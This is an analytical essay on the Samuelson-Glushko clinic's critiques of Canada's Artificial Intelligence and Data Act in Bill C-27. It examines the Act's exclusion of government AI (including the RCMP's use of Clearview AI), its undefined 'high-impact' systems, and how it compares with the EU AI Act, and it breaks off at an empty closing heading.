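# CIPPIC's critique of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Bill C-27)

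## The clinic, the bill and what CIPPIC submitted

The Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) is a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law. Its lawyers and students work on privacy, free expression, intellectual property, telecommunications and the governance of data and algorithms. In June 2023 the clinic published *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023), a critique of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have been the first federal law on how private companies in Canada develop and use AI. The clinic objected that AIDA left out the government's own use of AI, did not define the "high-impact" systems it mainly regulated, and put a minister rather than an independent regulator in charge of enforcement. Parliament never passed AIDA. CIPPIC returned to the subject in a 2026 brief on what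 a future AI law should contain.

AIDA was one of three proposed laws in Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the privacy rules for businesses in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have set up a tribunal to impose the penalties that the Privacy Commissioner recommended under the CPPA. AIDA would have regulated international and interprovincial trade in AI systems.

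Of the three laws proposed in Bill C-27, only AIDA was new. The government had already introduced versions of the other two in November 2020 as Bill C-11, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved in August 2021 (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, Library of Parliament). The privacy parts of Bill C-27 had therefore been through one round of public argument before they reached the House, while AIDA's drafters had no earlier bill to learn from.

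### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA began with a broad definition of an AI system as any technological system that processes data about human activities, wholly or partly on its own, using machine learning or another technique, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. That definition covers both chatbots and models that score loan applications.

The duties fell on a "person responsible" for such a system, meaning anyone who, in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce, designed or developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation. A software firm that built a hiring tool and a national employer that ran it could both have been responsible for the same system, each for its own part. The trade and commerce condition also excluded the government, since a department that builds a system for its own use is not trading in it.

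Most of the obligations applied only to "high-impact" systems. AIDA left the definition of that term to later regulations, so a company reading the bill in 2022 could not tell whether it had such a system. Anyone responsible for one had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm and biased output from its use. The bill also imposed transparency and notification duties. Charland and colleagues place all of these obligations in sections 6 to 12.

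Sections 13 to 21 would have let the minister make orders, such as requiring a third-party audit. The strongest order would have made an organisation stop using a high-impact system or stop making it available, but the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system gave rise to a serious risk of imminent harm. This reads like an emergency power. It seems better suited to a system that is about to hurt someone than to one that rejects the wrong applicants slightly too often over several years.

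The Act would have backed the orders with administrative monetary penalties, which are charges for violations that do not need a criminal prosecution, and with fines for breaching its obligations. It would also have created new criminal offences relating to AI systems, punishable by a fine or a prison term. The minister could have designated an official, the AI and Data Commissioner, to help administer and enforce the Act, but the commissioner would have worked under the minister.

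### From introduction to prorogation

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry introduced Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022. On March 13, 2023, the minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published a companion document explaining how it intended AIDA to work. The document had no legal force, but the bill left so much to regulations that readers had few other clues to the government's intentions. Liauw and Krishnamurthy rely on it as evidence of those intentions.

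The House of Commons referred the bill to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) on April 24, 2023, according to the committee's proceedings (2023). Hearings opened on September 26, 2023. That day, 45 groups, experts and academics released an open letter to the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, calling for major changes, according to Tech Newsday's *Experts urge changes to proposed Canadian privacy, AI laws before today's hearing* (2023).

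At that first hearing, Champagne outlined areas where the government would consider amending both the CPPA and AIDA, and two days later the committee adopted a motion to obtain the draft amendments. The minister's follow-up letter to the committee is dated November 28 (ISED, 2023). So for about two months, witnesses were commenting on a text that the government had said it might change. The clinic's report predates these events. Its objections are to AIDA as introduced in June 2022, and a fair test of them has to distinguish that text from the amended one.

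By April 12, 2024, INDU had finished hearing witnesses and had received numerous briefs, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Understanding Bill C-27 From The INDU Committee Review* (2024). Three days later, members were working through the bill clause by clause, with ISED officials there to answer questions, according to The Wire Report's *INDU committee takes out "accepted practices" language from C-27* (2024). They had not finished when the prorogation of Parliament on January 6, 2025 ended the session, so the bill lapsed, as unfinished government bills do when a session ends.

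Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame delay, which they trace to a series of missed opportunities in the government's handling of AIDA. The timeline partly supports this view, since fifteen months passed between the bill's introduction and its first committee hearing, about half the bill's life.

No federal AI law had replaced AIDA by June 2026, when CIPPIC's *Toward a Framework for Rights-Based AI Regulation in Canada* (2026) said Canada lacked an AI legal framework. Privacy reform has moved faster. That same month, the government had a new privacy bill before Parliament, Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It would replace the privacy portions of PIPEDA, as privacylawyer.ca's *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026) explains. The CPPA in Bill C-27 would have done the same.

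### The 2023 report

*Planned Obsolescence* is short: nine numbered pages and 68 footnotes. Melissa Liauw was a third-year law student and an intern at the clinic, and Vivek Krishnamurthy was its director. When CIPPIC (2023) released the report on June 15, it said that the interns had done most of the writing on this paper and a companion one, with Krishnamurthy's assistance. (The cover carries a stray "March 2023" above the June date.)

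Liauw and Krishnamurthy compare AIDA with the draft AI Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on April 21, 2021. The draft sorted AI by risk. It banned some uses, put heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for systems that posed limited risks. They note that both proposals define AI broadly, use a similar concept of harm and create a new authority to oversee the law. They argue that AIDA departs from the European draft in three ways that disadvantage the public, and they recommend a change for each. AIDA should cover the public sector, define "high-impact system" in the Act itself, and have an independent regulator to administer and enforce it.

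CIPPIC addresses all three recommendations to the federal government, not to INDU. It does not claim the ideas as its own, and a footnote to the recommendations cites a November 2022 paper on AIDA by Christelle Tessono and colleagues for the Cybersecure Policy Exchange.

A comparison like this makes it harder to argue that the job could not be done, because European drafters had written down what Canada's had left out. It does not show that the European wording would work. Neither text was in force in June 2023, and the European one was still a draft that could change.

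Liauw and Krishnamurthy acknowledge the benchmark's faults and spend most of a page on them. Some critics thought the draft too prescriptive to cope with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Human Rights Watch thought its safeguards too narrow to protect people's rights to social security and an adequate standard of living. Others worried about harmonised standards, the technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies with EU law. They feared that the bodies writing these standards might set weak ones, and were concerned that nobody yet knew how to check whether an AI system met such a standard.

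CIPPIC concludes from this that AIDA must be in even worse shape, since it falls short of a European text that has itself been criticized. The inference works for the Human Rights Watch complaint, because if the stronger text protects rights too little, the weaker one presumably does too. It does not work for the complaint about prescriptiveness, since CIPPIC acknowledges that AIDA's looser drafting could make it more adaptable to new technology. The worry about standards concerns a European mechanism, and CIPPIC never asks whether AIDA would have relied on anything similar. These problems do not undermine the three recommendations, which rest on the direct comparison, but they leave the report's most pessimistic claim, that AIDA risked being obsolete the moment it came into force, with less support than the title suggests.

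The report barely addresses the privacy side of Bill C-27. It lists the CPPA as one of the bill's components and cites the Privacy Commissioner, who would have overseen the CPPA, as an example of a properly independent official. Its closing appeal to Canadians' privacy rights is about AIDA, and none of its recommendations concern the CPPA.

The clinic put its privacy criticism in the companion paper it released the same day. *Every Child Left Behind* (Hua and Krishnamurthy, 2023) uses the same method with different benchmarks, the United Kingdom's and California's design codes for online services that children are likely to use. The CPPA would have treated minors' personal information as sensitive, which Hua and Krishnamurthy consider progress, but it never defined "minor". They wanted three additions: a duty to put the best interests of the child first, privacy settings that default to the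 highest level, and mandatory risk assessments before a company handles children's data.

### What reached the committee

Krishnamurthy did appear before INDU during its study of Bill C-27, though by then he had left CIPPIC for the University of Colorado. He spoke at the committee's 92nd meeting, the last before October 31, 2023. In his opening statement, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he told members about the two 2023 reports, including the AI critique he co-wrote, and offered to share his thoughts on AIDA. The rest of the statement was about children's privacy and did not set out the critique's arguments.

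The clinic published a second paper on AIDA on January 31, 2024, and it calls this one a brief. *The Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2024) urges the federal government to consult broadly and to strengthen the Act. It repeats two of the 2023 demands in firmer form: AIDA should extend to federal institutions, now expressly including defence and security bodies, and the AI and Data Commissioner should be fully independent. CIPPIC also newly asked for the concepts of harm and biased output to cover groups and communities as well as individuals, and for a ban on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

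Both additions go further than the earlier report. Liauw and Krishnamurthy had described the European bans without asking Canada to copy them, and had listed the definition of harm as something AIDA and the European draft shared. Seven months later the clinic treated that definition as a defect. The demands in the 2024 announcement, which came out two months after the minister's letter about amendments, do not include the call for a statutory definition of "high-impact system".

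CIPPIC's *Publications* page lists four papers on Bill C-27. The fourth is *A Critical Look at Bill C-27's Consumer Privacy Protection Act*, so they are split evenly between AI and privacy.

The announcements of the 2023 reports and the 2024 brief do not mention INDU. It is unclear whether CIPPIC filed a brief in the Bill C-27 study or signed the September 2023 open letter, because neither the committee's published list of briefs nor the letter's full list of signatures was available. Shared arguments do not settle either question, because they were widespread by then. For example, a joint letter on AIDA from OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, also criticized the government for not planning rules for the public and private sectors together.

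CIPPIC announced on June 3, 2026 that it had submitted a brief to INDU for the committee's study of the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in Canada's strategic industries. No AI bill was under consideration this time, so the clinic could say what it wanted without working from a draft. In its summary, CIPPIC calls AIDA an important first attempt whose definitions, governance structure and enforcement model drew substantial criticism, and advises Parliament to learn from the bill rather than revive it.

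## Government use of AI left outside the law

AIDA would have bound private companies but not the federal government, which was CIPPIC's first objection. Liauw and Krishnamurthy saw little sense in this distinction, given the part played in people's lives by federal agencies such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP, the national police force) and the Canada Border Services Agency.

### The two exclusions in section 3

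Under section 3(1), AIDA did not apply to a "government institution" as defined in the Privacy Act, which governs how federal bodies handle personal information. *Re: Bill C-27* (2024), a submission on AIDA, quotes the definition, which covers federal departments, bodies on a list attached to the Privacy Act, and Crown corporations (government-owned companies) and their wholly owned subsidiaries.

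Section 3(2) exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment. The Act would therefore not have applied to a surveillance tool that a private contractor built under their direction. By regulation, the government could also have exempted products, services and activities directed or controlled by anyone responsible for a federal or provincial department or agency. This power was not limited to security work, so the government could have exempted a benefits agency's systems without going back to Parliament.

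CIPPIC's 2023 argument concerned only section 3(1), but others went further. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues had already objected to both exclusions in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (2022). In *Submission to The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on Bill C-27* (2023), written for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, Kim and Thomasen asked INDU to remove section 3 altogether. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition that follows national security law, concentrated on section 3(2) and wanted it rescinded. In testimony on openparliament.ca, its witness asked what would happen if someone leaked, stole or sold an unassessed security tool abroad. The MP Dan Albas complained in the House in November 2022 that the government had given itself "the ultimate loophole", as openparliament.ca records. Despite these objections, the minister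 kept section 3(1), which still appears in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's copy of AIDA incorporating the November 2023 amendments.

The draft EU AI Act covered public bodies as well as companies. It excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, as well as foreign governments and international organisations using AI under certain law enforcement agreements. Section 3(2) was much broader than the military exclusion. Tessono and colleagues mention that Canada's Department of National Defence had used two AI-driven hiring services. The European draft would have covered a similar hiring tool because it is not exclusively military, while section 3(2) would have exempted it if the minister controlled it. CIPPIC used the European draft as its benchmark and could have drawn a good argument against section 3(2) from this difference,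 but it did not do so in 2023. It did not ask for defence and security bodies to be included until its 2024 brief.

### The RCMP and Clearview AI

CIPPIC illustrates the risk with the RCMP's use of Clearview AI, an American company that copied more than three billion images from websites without the consent of the people in them. A customer uploads a photograph of a face, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The RCMP bought two licences in October 2019, and its members also used 17 free trial accounts. The RCMP lost access in July 2020, when Clearview withdrew from Canada during an investigation by the federal Privacy Commissioner.

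The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) describes a police force that did not know how its own members were using Clearview's facial recognition software. In January 2020 the RCMP told the Commissioner's office that it had not used the software. It corrected this only after reports that Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP, had been stolen. It then said that it used the software mainly to find and rescue abused children. But Clearview's records showed 521 searches from RCMP accounts, of which only 33 came from accounts labelled for victim identification. The RCMP could not account for about 85% of the searches.

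The Commissioner found that the RCMP had breached section 4 of the Privacy Act, which allows an institution to collect personal information only when it relates directly to one of its programs or activities. The Commissioner reasoned that a police program cannot include unlawful activity, and that because Clearview had gathered its images unlawfully, collecting them from Clearview fell outside any legitimate program. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that section 4 imposes no express duty to check a supplier's compliance with privacy law and that such a duty would be unreasonable. It still agreed to carry out the recommendations, and the Commissioner urged Parliament to amend the Act to make the duty clear.

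The RCMP's use of Clearview broke an existing law. Treasury Board policy also required a privacy impact assessment for such a new program. By June 2020, eight months after it started using Clearview, the force had completed only the checklist for deciding whether it needed an assessment. The Commissioner's office thought that proper vetting could have prevented the breach. The case is therefore good evidence that federal agencies can misuse AI, but weaker evidence that bringing them under another statute would solve the problem.

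The European draft would at least have set specific rules for biometric identification. As the Commissioner's office describes it, police could have used real-time facial recognition in public spaces only with a judge's authorisation and for purposes such as terrorism cases and searches for missing children. Other remote biometric identification would have counted as high-risk, with duties that included logging. Clearview searches would probably have fallen into this group because they compare a stored photograph with a database, and logs could then have shown what the other 85% of the searches were for.

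### Whether the Directive applied

Liauw and Krishnamurthy write of leaving federal AI use "entirely unregulated", but in the next sentence they acknowledge that the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which set rules for the federal government's own algorithms, imposed some constraints. They then object that the Directive did not prevent the RCMP from using Clearview, which is true but gives the impression that the Directive applied and failed.

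The dates suggest that the Directive did not cover the RCMP's licences. The government launched the Directive on March 4, 2019, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). It took effect on April 1, 2019, but departments had a year to comply. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) limits it to systems that departments developed or procured after April 1, 2020. The RCMP had bought its licences about six months before that date.

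Some of the trial accounts may have come later, but the Directive almost certainly never covered police use of facial recognition. It applied only to systems that made or recommended an "administrative decision about a client" in services to the public. An officer who searches for a face is looking for a lead, and the RCMP's child exploitation centre told its members to treat Clearview's results as leads. Becoming a suspect arguably affects a person's legal interests, but calling the suspect a client of a government service is a stretch. CIPPIC would have had a better argument if it had said that the Directive did not apply, because a rule that does not cover police facial recognition leaves a larger gap than a rule that the police ignored.

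CIPPIC also calls the Directive a mere regulation that a later government could easily undo. The Directive is weaker than a regulation because the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issues it as internal policy and decides what happens to a department that does not comply.

The government has so far mostly widened the scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. After a third review, the chief information officer announced changes in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the 2023 text is no longer limited to external services. The June 2025 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives facial recognition that targets people for additional scrutiny as an example of a covered use. It also treats launching an investigation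 into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. Systems that predate the April 2020 cut-off are still exempt unless a department modifies them significantly. If the RCMP bought a tool like Clearview today for use in investigations, it would probably have to complete an impact assessment and publish the results.

### The case for a private-sector law

The government described AIDA as a private-sector law but gave little argument for limiting it that way. ISED's *Bill C-27 summary* presents the bill as a way to strengthen private-sector privacy law and create rules for responsible AI. In its companion document, ISED calls AIDA the first step towards a new regulatory system. A first step can reasonably be partial, but that does not explain why rules for government use of AI should come later.

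The government's best defence is probably that it already had the Privacy Act and the Directive, and that a minister of industry would be badly placed to police cabinet colleagues. The Clearview affair weakens the first argument, because the Privacy Act did not stop the RCMP and the Directive did not apply. The second argument justifies choosing a different regulator for government AI, but not leaving it without statutory duties.

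### What deleting the exclusion would have done

Removing the exclusion in section 3(1) would probably not have brought the RCMP under AIDA's main duties, because the trade and commerce condition would still have limited those duties. Clearview was trading, but the RCMP was only a customer. The RCMP's control of its officers' accounts might count as managing the tool's operation, but it would also have to do so in the course of trade, and investigating crimes is not trade. The purchase crossed a border, but a court would have to read the condition very broadly to treat every government buyer as a trader.

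Deleting section 3(1) would have mattered more for Crown corporations. Canada Post, for example, sells its services across provincial borders, so it could have met the trade condition, but section 3(1) excluded it. Deletion might also have exposed police forces to one of AIDA's offences. The summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* describes a prohibition on possessing or using illegally obtained personal information to build or use an AI system, and mentions no trade condition. Prosecutors might still have struggled to prove the offence against a force that, like the RCMP, had relied on the seller's assurance that its images were publicly available.

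Clearview could have owed duties under the bill as introduced, since it sold its service into Canada. But duties on a seller are a poor substitute for duties on the police, because a seller can test how often its software picks the wrong face but cannot decide whether officers should use it to identify protesters. Charlie Angus, the MP whose complaint began the Commissioner's investigation, was worried about that use.

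Kim and Thomasen wanted section 3 removed and noted that, because of the trade limit, government AI would also need further regulation. Liauw and Krishnamurthy quote the trade wording in a footnote but do not discuss its effect. Their recommendation still holds because they asked for amendments to cover the public sector, not just for the deletion of a clause. Such an amendment would have had to create a new duty for federal institutions that use AI, based on Parliament's authority over the government's own departments instead of its authority over trade. The Privacy Act already binds federal institutions whether or not they are trading. Tessono and colleagues say there is "no legal or constitutional reason" to exempt federal institutions. This seems right about Parliament's powers, but AIDA's existing duties would not necessarily have fitted those institutions once the exemption was gone.

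### The 2026 brief

In its 2026 brief, CIPPIC makes four complaints about the current Directive and takes a more promising approach by asking Parliament to turn the Directive's principles into statutory rights.

CIPPIC is right that the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies only to the federal public service, and it does not cover all of that. According to the scope guide, it covers about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency's own statute exempts it, although tax assessment is one of the government uses of AI that worry CIPPIC. The Directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems, though departments are asked to comply for those systems as far as security allows.

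CIPPIC also objects that departments assess themselves, with no audit or enforcement. Departments do assess their own systems, using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The October 2025 version is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place a system on one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so an unknown answer to a risk question is scored as the lowest risk.

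Mitigation can also lower the level. A system that scores 90 of the 169 possible risk points, or 53%, is in Level III. If the department earns at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score, which brings the score down to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. Under the 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, so a department's answers about its own safeguards can determine whether a person has to be involved.

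The phrase "no audit or enforcement" slightly overstates the problem. The Secretariat oversees compliance, systems above Level I need expert review, and the Treasury Board must approve those at Level IV. But there is no check from outside the government with the power to compel anything.

The third complaint is that the thresholds between levels predate generative AI and no longer reflect actual risk. The four-level scale is old, but the government revised the questionnaire in 2025, and the scope guide expressly covers generative AI. This complaint is the least convincing of the four because CIPPIC's summary gives no example of a system assigned to the wrong level.

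The last complaint, that individuals cannot enforce the Directive, is sound. The Directive requires departments to tell people about any existing recourse, but it creates none. Kim and Thomasen describe a case in which two Somali refugees lost their status after officials compared their photographs with those of two Kenyan citizens. The refugees alleged that the border agency had used Clearview, and the immigration minister refused to explain where the comparisons came from, citing the Privacy Act. On judicial review in 2022, the Federal Court found the decision unreasonable, but the refugees had to go to court without knowing how the government had matched their faces.

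CIPPIC proposes mandatory impact assessments, rights to an explanation and to human review, an independent audit authority, and a private right of action, which would let people sue. The right to an explanation would have helped the two refugees most. That right and the right to sue would have done little for the people whose faces the RCMP searched, because people can't use either against a search they never hear about. An auditor with access to the accounts could have found those searches, so the audit authority is the most valuable of these remedies for covert uses of AI.

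CIPPIC wants these rights to apply to provincial systems as well as federal ones. This makes the constitutional difficulty harder, because Parliament's authority over federal departments does not extend to a province's welfare office or police force. The brief's opening recommendation is for federal legislation "in areas of federal jurisdiction", but many of the policing and benefits decisions that CIPPIC is concerned about fall outside those areas.

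## The undefined "high-impact system"

CIPPIC's second objection was that AIDA would have left cabinet to define "high-impact system" in regulations after Parliament passed the Act. Liauw and Krishnamurthy considered this unacceptable because the point of the Act was to deal with the risks of these systems.

Suppose a ten-person company in Ottawa sells software that reads résumés and ranks job applicants, and a recruiter working for the customer decides whom to interview. The company has customers in several provinces, which matters because Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, reads AIDA's trade condition as covering for-profit organisations with customers outside their home province. If the company sold only in Ontario, AIDA would probably not have applied to it under any definition of "high-impact system".

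The bill as introduced gave the company no way to tell whether its software was high-impact. According to Deeth Williams Wall's copy of the text, it still required the company to assess this "in accordance with the regulations" and to keep a record of its reasons. In its companion document, the Government of Canada planned two years of consultation and drafting before the Act took effect, so the regulations would have come before the company had to make this assessment. The uncertainty would still have affected the company's planning, because in 2023 it could not tell whether to design its product around the new duties.

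### ISED's reasons and CIPPIC's answers

According to the companion document, leaving the criteria to regulations would let the government identify precisely which systems needed regulating, keep the rules compatible with foreign ones such as the EU AI Act, and update them as the technology changed. ISED also wanted to avoid unduly burdening Canada's AI industry.

CIPPIC answered that a definition in the Act would promote compatibility with the European law. This is only a partial answer, because a regulation could copy the European wording just as easily. CIPPIC also argued that people and businesses need a clear definition to know whether the Act covers them. This is true, but it counts against delay more than against regulations, which are binding once cabinet makes them and can be more precise than a statute.

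The clinic's weakest argument is that small businesses would have to consult three separate documents, presumably the Act, the regulations and the companion document. Once the regulations existed, a company would have had little reason to read the companion document. The European draft was also not simpler for everyone, because it referred manufacturers to a list of other product safety laws.

CIPPIC's best argument is that Parliament should set the criteria for high-impact systems. The government was asking members to vote on duties and penalties without telling them who would bear them, and a later cabinet could have narrowed the criteria without another vote. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, Sookman (2023) also objected to the lack of parliamentary oversight and called the companion document's criteria vague and without legal significance.

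### The case for flexible regulation

The preamble to Bill C-27 promised an "agile" regulatory framework. The term comes from software development, where it means working in small steps and adjusting to results. Scassa describes how the World Economic Forum and others apply it to regulation. Under this approach, a regulator learns as a technology develops, relies on guidance and standards that it can revise quickly, and may run "sandboxes" in which companies test new products under supervision. This suits AI reasonably well, because nobody can list all its risks in advance.

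Scassa objects that AIDA moved the rules from the Act into regulations and created no separate regulator to experiment with them. Scassa calls the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque" and warns that cabinet might never make those regulations. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, for example, included a right to sue that had still not taken effect twelve years later.

This shows that the "agile" label is wrong, but ISED can still make the more modest argument that cabinet can usually amend a regulation faster than Parliament can amend an Act. Parliament could have allowed for that speed without leaving the definition empty, by putting a list in the Act and letting cabinet update it, much as the European draft let the European Commission add uses to its own list.

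### The European categories and the count of definitions

The draft EU AI Act sorted AI systems into four categories of risk. The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), from a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, gives examples of each of the regulated ones:

- Unacceptable risk: the draft banned these systems, which included social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation that causes harm.
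- High risk: these systems, such as those used in education or for biometric identification, had to meet detailed requirements before going on the market.
- Limited risk: people had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, unless this was obvious.
- Minimal risk: everything else, with no new requirements.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system could be high-risk because it was part of a product already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or because its use was listed in an annex. The annex included recruitment and expressly mentioned software that screens or filters applications, so the Ottawa company could have checked there whether its system would be high-risk in Europe.

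CIPPIC supports its criticism by noting that the European draft defines 44 terms and AIDA defines nine. Both numbers are correct, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. AIDA's nine definitions include those of "person", "Minister" and "high-impact system", and the last is the definition CIPPIC says is missing. The European draft's 44 terms do not include "high-risk AI system", because a separate article and the annexes set out what that term covers.

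Laws with many definitions have them mostly because they impose many duties. CIPPIC points out that the European draft distinguishes "training data" from "validation data". The draft needed both terms because it set quality requirements for the data used to build high-risk systems. AIDA as introduced had no comparable requirements, so adding the definitions alone would have changed nothing. The amendments the minister proposed in November 2023 would have raised the number of definitions in AIDA only from nine to eleven, but they would have replaced the most important one.

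### The screening software under the factors and CIPPIC's test

The companion document lists seven factors for deciding whether a system is high-impact:

- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights
- the severity of the potential harm
- the scale of use
- harm that has already happened
- whether people can realistically opt out
- the age of those affected, or imbalances in their economic or social circumstances
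- how well another law already deals with the risk

Most of these factors suggest that the screening software is high-impact. ISED cited a multinational company's résumé-screening system that discriminated against women. A rejected applicant may lose income, usually cannot opt out, and has less power than the employer. But a ten-person company may have few customers, and human rights law already prohibits discrimination in hiring. ISED did not say how to weigh the factors. It named employment screening systems among those that interested the government, so the company could reasonably have expected the regulations to cover its product. But the company could not have relied on this, because the document had no legal force.

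CIPPIC's own proposal was to define high-impact systems as those with a "high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians". This definition can be difficult to apply. If hiring software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, it affects the women's right to equal treatment under human rights law. If it ranks people lower because their résumés have two columns, they may lose just as much income, but it is hard to say which of their rights it has affected. Nobody has a legal right to a particular job, and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments, not private employers.

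The size of the impact is also hard to judge. Missing one interview seems minor, but a person might miss forty if forty employers use the same software. When the company launches the product, it cannot know how many employers will buy it. CIPPIC also does not explain whether "Canadians" includes permanent residents looking for work, or whether a risk of physical injury counts as an impact on rights, while ISED's factors at least mention health and safety.

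Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* describes high-risk systems under the adopted European law in similarly general terms, as those with a significant harmful impact on health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike the Canadian bill, the European law has annexes that list the products and uses for companies to check.

CIPPIC thought the companion document identified the right considerations and wanted Parliament to put them in the Act alongside its test. This would have given them legal force and made them harder for a later cabinet to change. But the Ottawa company would still have had to weigh seven factors without knowing which mattered most, so the proposal addressed CIPPIC's concern about Parliament's role much better than its concern about certainty.

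### The minister's seven classes

The minister's amendments came closer to the European approach. Under them, a system would be high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule to the Act. According to ISED, the classes covered employment, access to services, biometrics, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, decisions by courts and administrative bodies, and policing.

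The employment class expressly included recruitment and hiring, so it would have covered the screening software. Before putting a new version on the market, the company would have had to assess the harm that version could foreseeably cause, set up and test measures to reduce harm and bias, include features for human oversight, and write a manual for its customers. ISED intended the effort to vary with the risk but left much of the detail to regulations.

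Cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes, but only after considering how severe and widespread the adverse impacts might be, who might suffer them, and whether another law already regulated the systems adequately. ISED compared this with the Hazardous Products Act, which also uses a schedule. The arrangement would have given CIPPIC most of what it had asked for, because Parliament would have approved both the first list and the criteria for changing it.

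Business groups supported having a list of classes but thought this one was too long. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that the definition belonged in the bill, but complained that the classes did not depend on whether a system caused harm or how serious that harm was. It noted that "services" could include home maintenance and entertainment. The Canadian Bankers Association, in *CBA Recommendations on Bill C‑27 Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, wanted the Act to remain based on principles, with technology-specific matters left to regulations, but it also wanted the Act to include risk thresholds within each class.

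The Chamber would have limited the employment class to systems that make significant decisions without human review. This would probably have exempted the Ottawa company, because a recruiter makes the final choice. The exemption would have been a bad one, because a recruiter who opens only the 20 applications that the software ranks highest out of 500 has not reviewed the other 480, and those are the applicants a biased ranking harms.

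The Dais worried about what the list left out. At its roundtable of more than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry, participants welcomed the move away from companies assessing their own systems, but feared that specific classes could exclude AI used in financial services or immigration. The concern about finance seems overstated for lending, because the class on services covered decisions about whether to provide a service to someone and at what cost. Immigration was a real gap, partly because the Act excluded government. The Dais also thought that systems claiming to read a person's state of mind from biometric data should be banned, while the minister's list would have allowed them subject to duties.

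The Dais recommended putting both the factors and a minimum list in the Act, with a power to add to the list by regulation. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who supported AIDA's flexible approach, similarly asked INDU for criteria alongside the classes and called the missing definition the bill's "most striking omission" (testimony on openparliament.ca). This combination seems better than either part alone, because the list gives the Ottawa company an answer and the criteria help cabinet deal with uses nobody has thought of yet.

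### General-purpose models and the adopted EU law

CIPPIC acknowledged the criticism that the European draft was too prescriptive for general-purpose models, which also supports ISED's case for flexibility. A list of intended uses works for software sold to screen job applicants, but less well for a chatbot sold for no particular purpose that an employer then uses to rank résumés. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021, about nineteen months before ChatGPT was released.

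European Union legislators fixed this by adding a chapter on general-purpose models to the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025.

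In Europe, someone who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one now takes on the duties of its provider. If the Ottawa company built its software on another firm's chatbot and sold it there, it would be responsible for the result. The minister's amendments also included duties for general-purpose systems, but the Chamber objected that these, unlike the European ones, did not vary with risk.

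The EU AI Act as adopted defines 68 terms, up from 44 in the draft. It also replaced the draft's list of AI techniques with a definition based on how a system infers its outputs from the inputs it receives. ISED amended its definition of AI in a similar way.

Recruitment stayed on the high-risk list, but the adopted Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts résumés to a common format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not if it profiles them, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate them. A statutory list makes the question easier, but companies, including small ones, still need guidance beyond the Act to make these distinctions. Dastra, a compliance software company, describes draft EU guidelines that explain the exemption and give employment examples.

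The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. Software that goes on the market before its deadline is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. The minister's amendments were stricter and would have required existing systems to comply by a date set in regulations, a requirement the Chamber had also objected to.

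The 2026 changes also simplify paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, which would help a business with ten employees. They weaken one of CIPPIC's examples of high-risk products, radio equipment, because equipment that needs outside assessment only for risks such as radio interference no longer counts as high-risk.

### Risk classification in the 2026 brief

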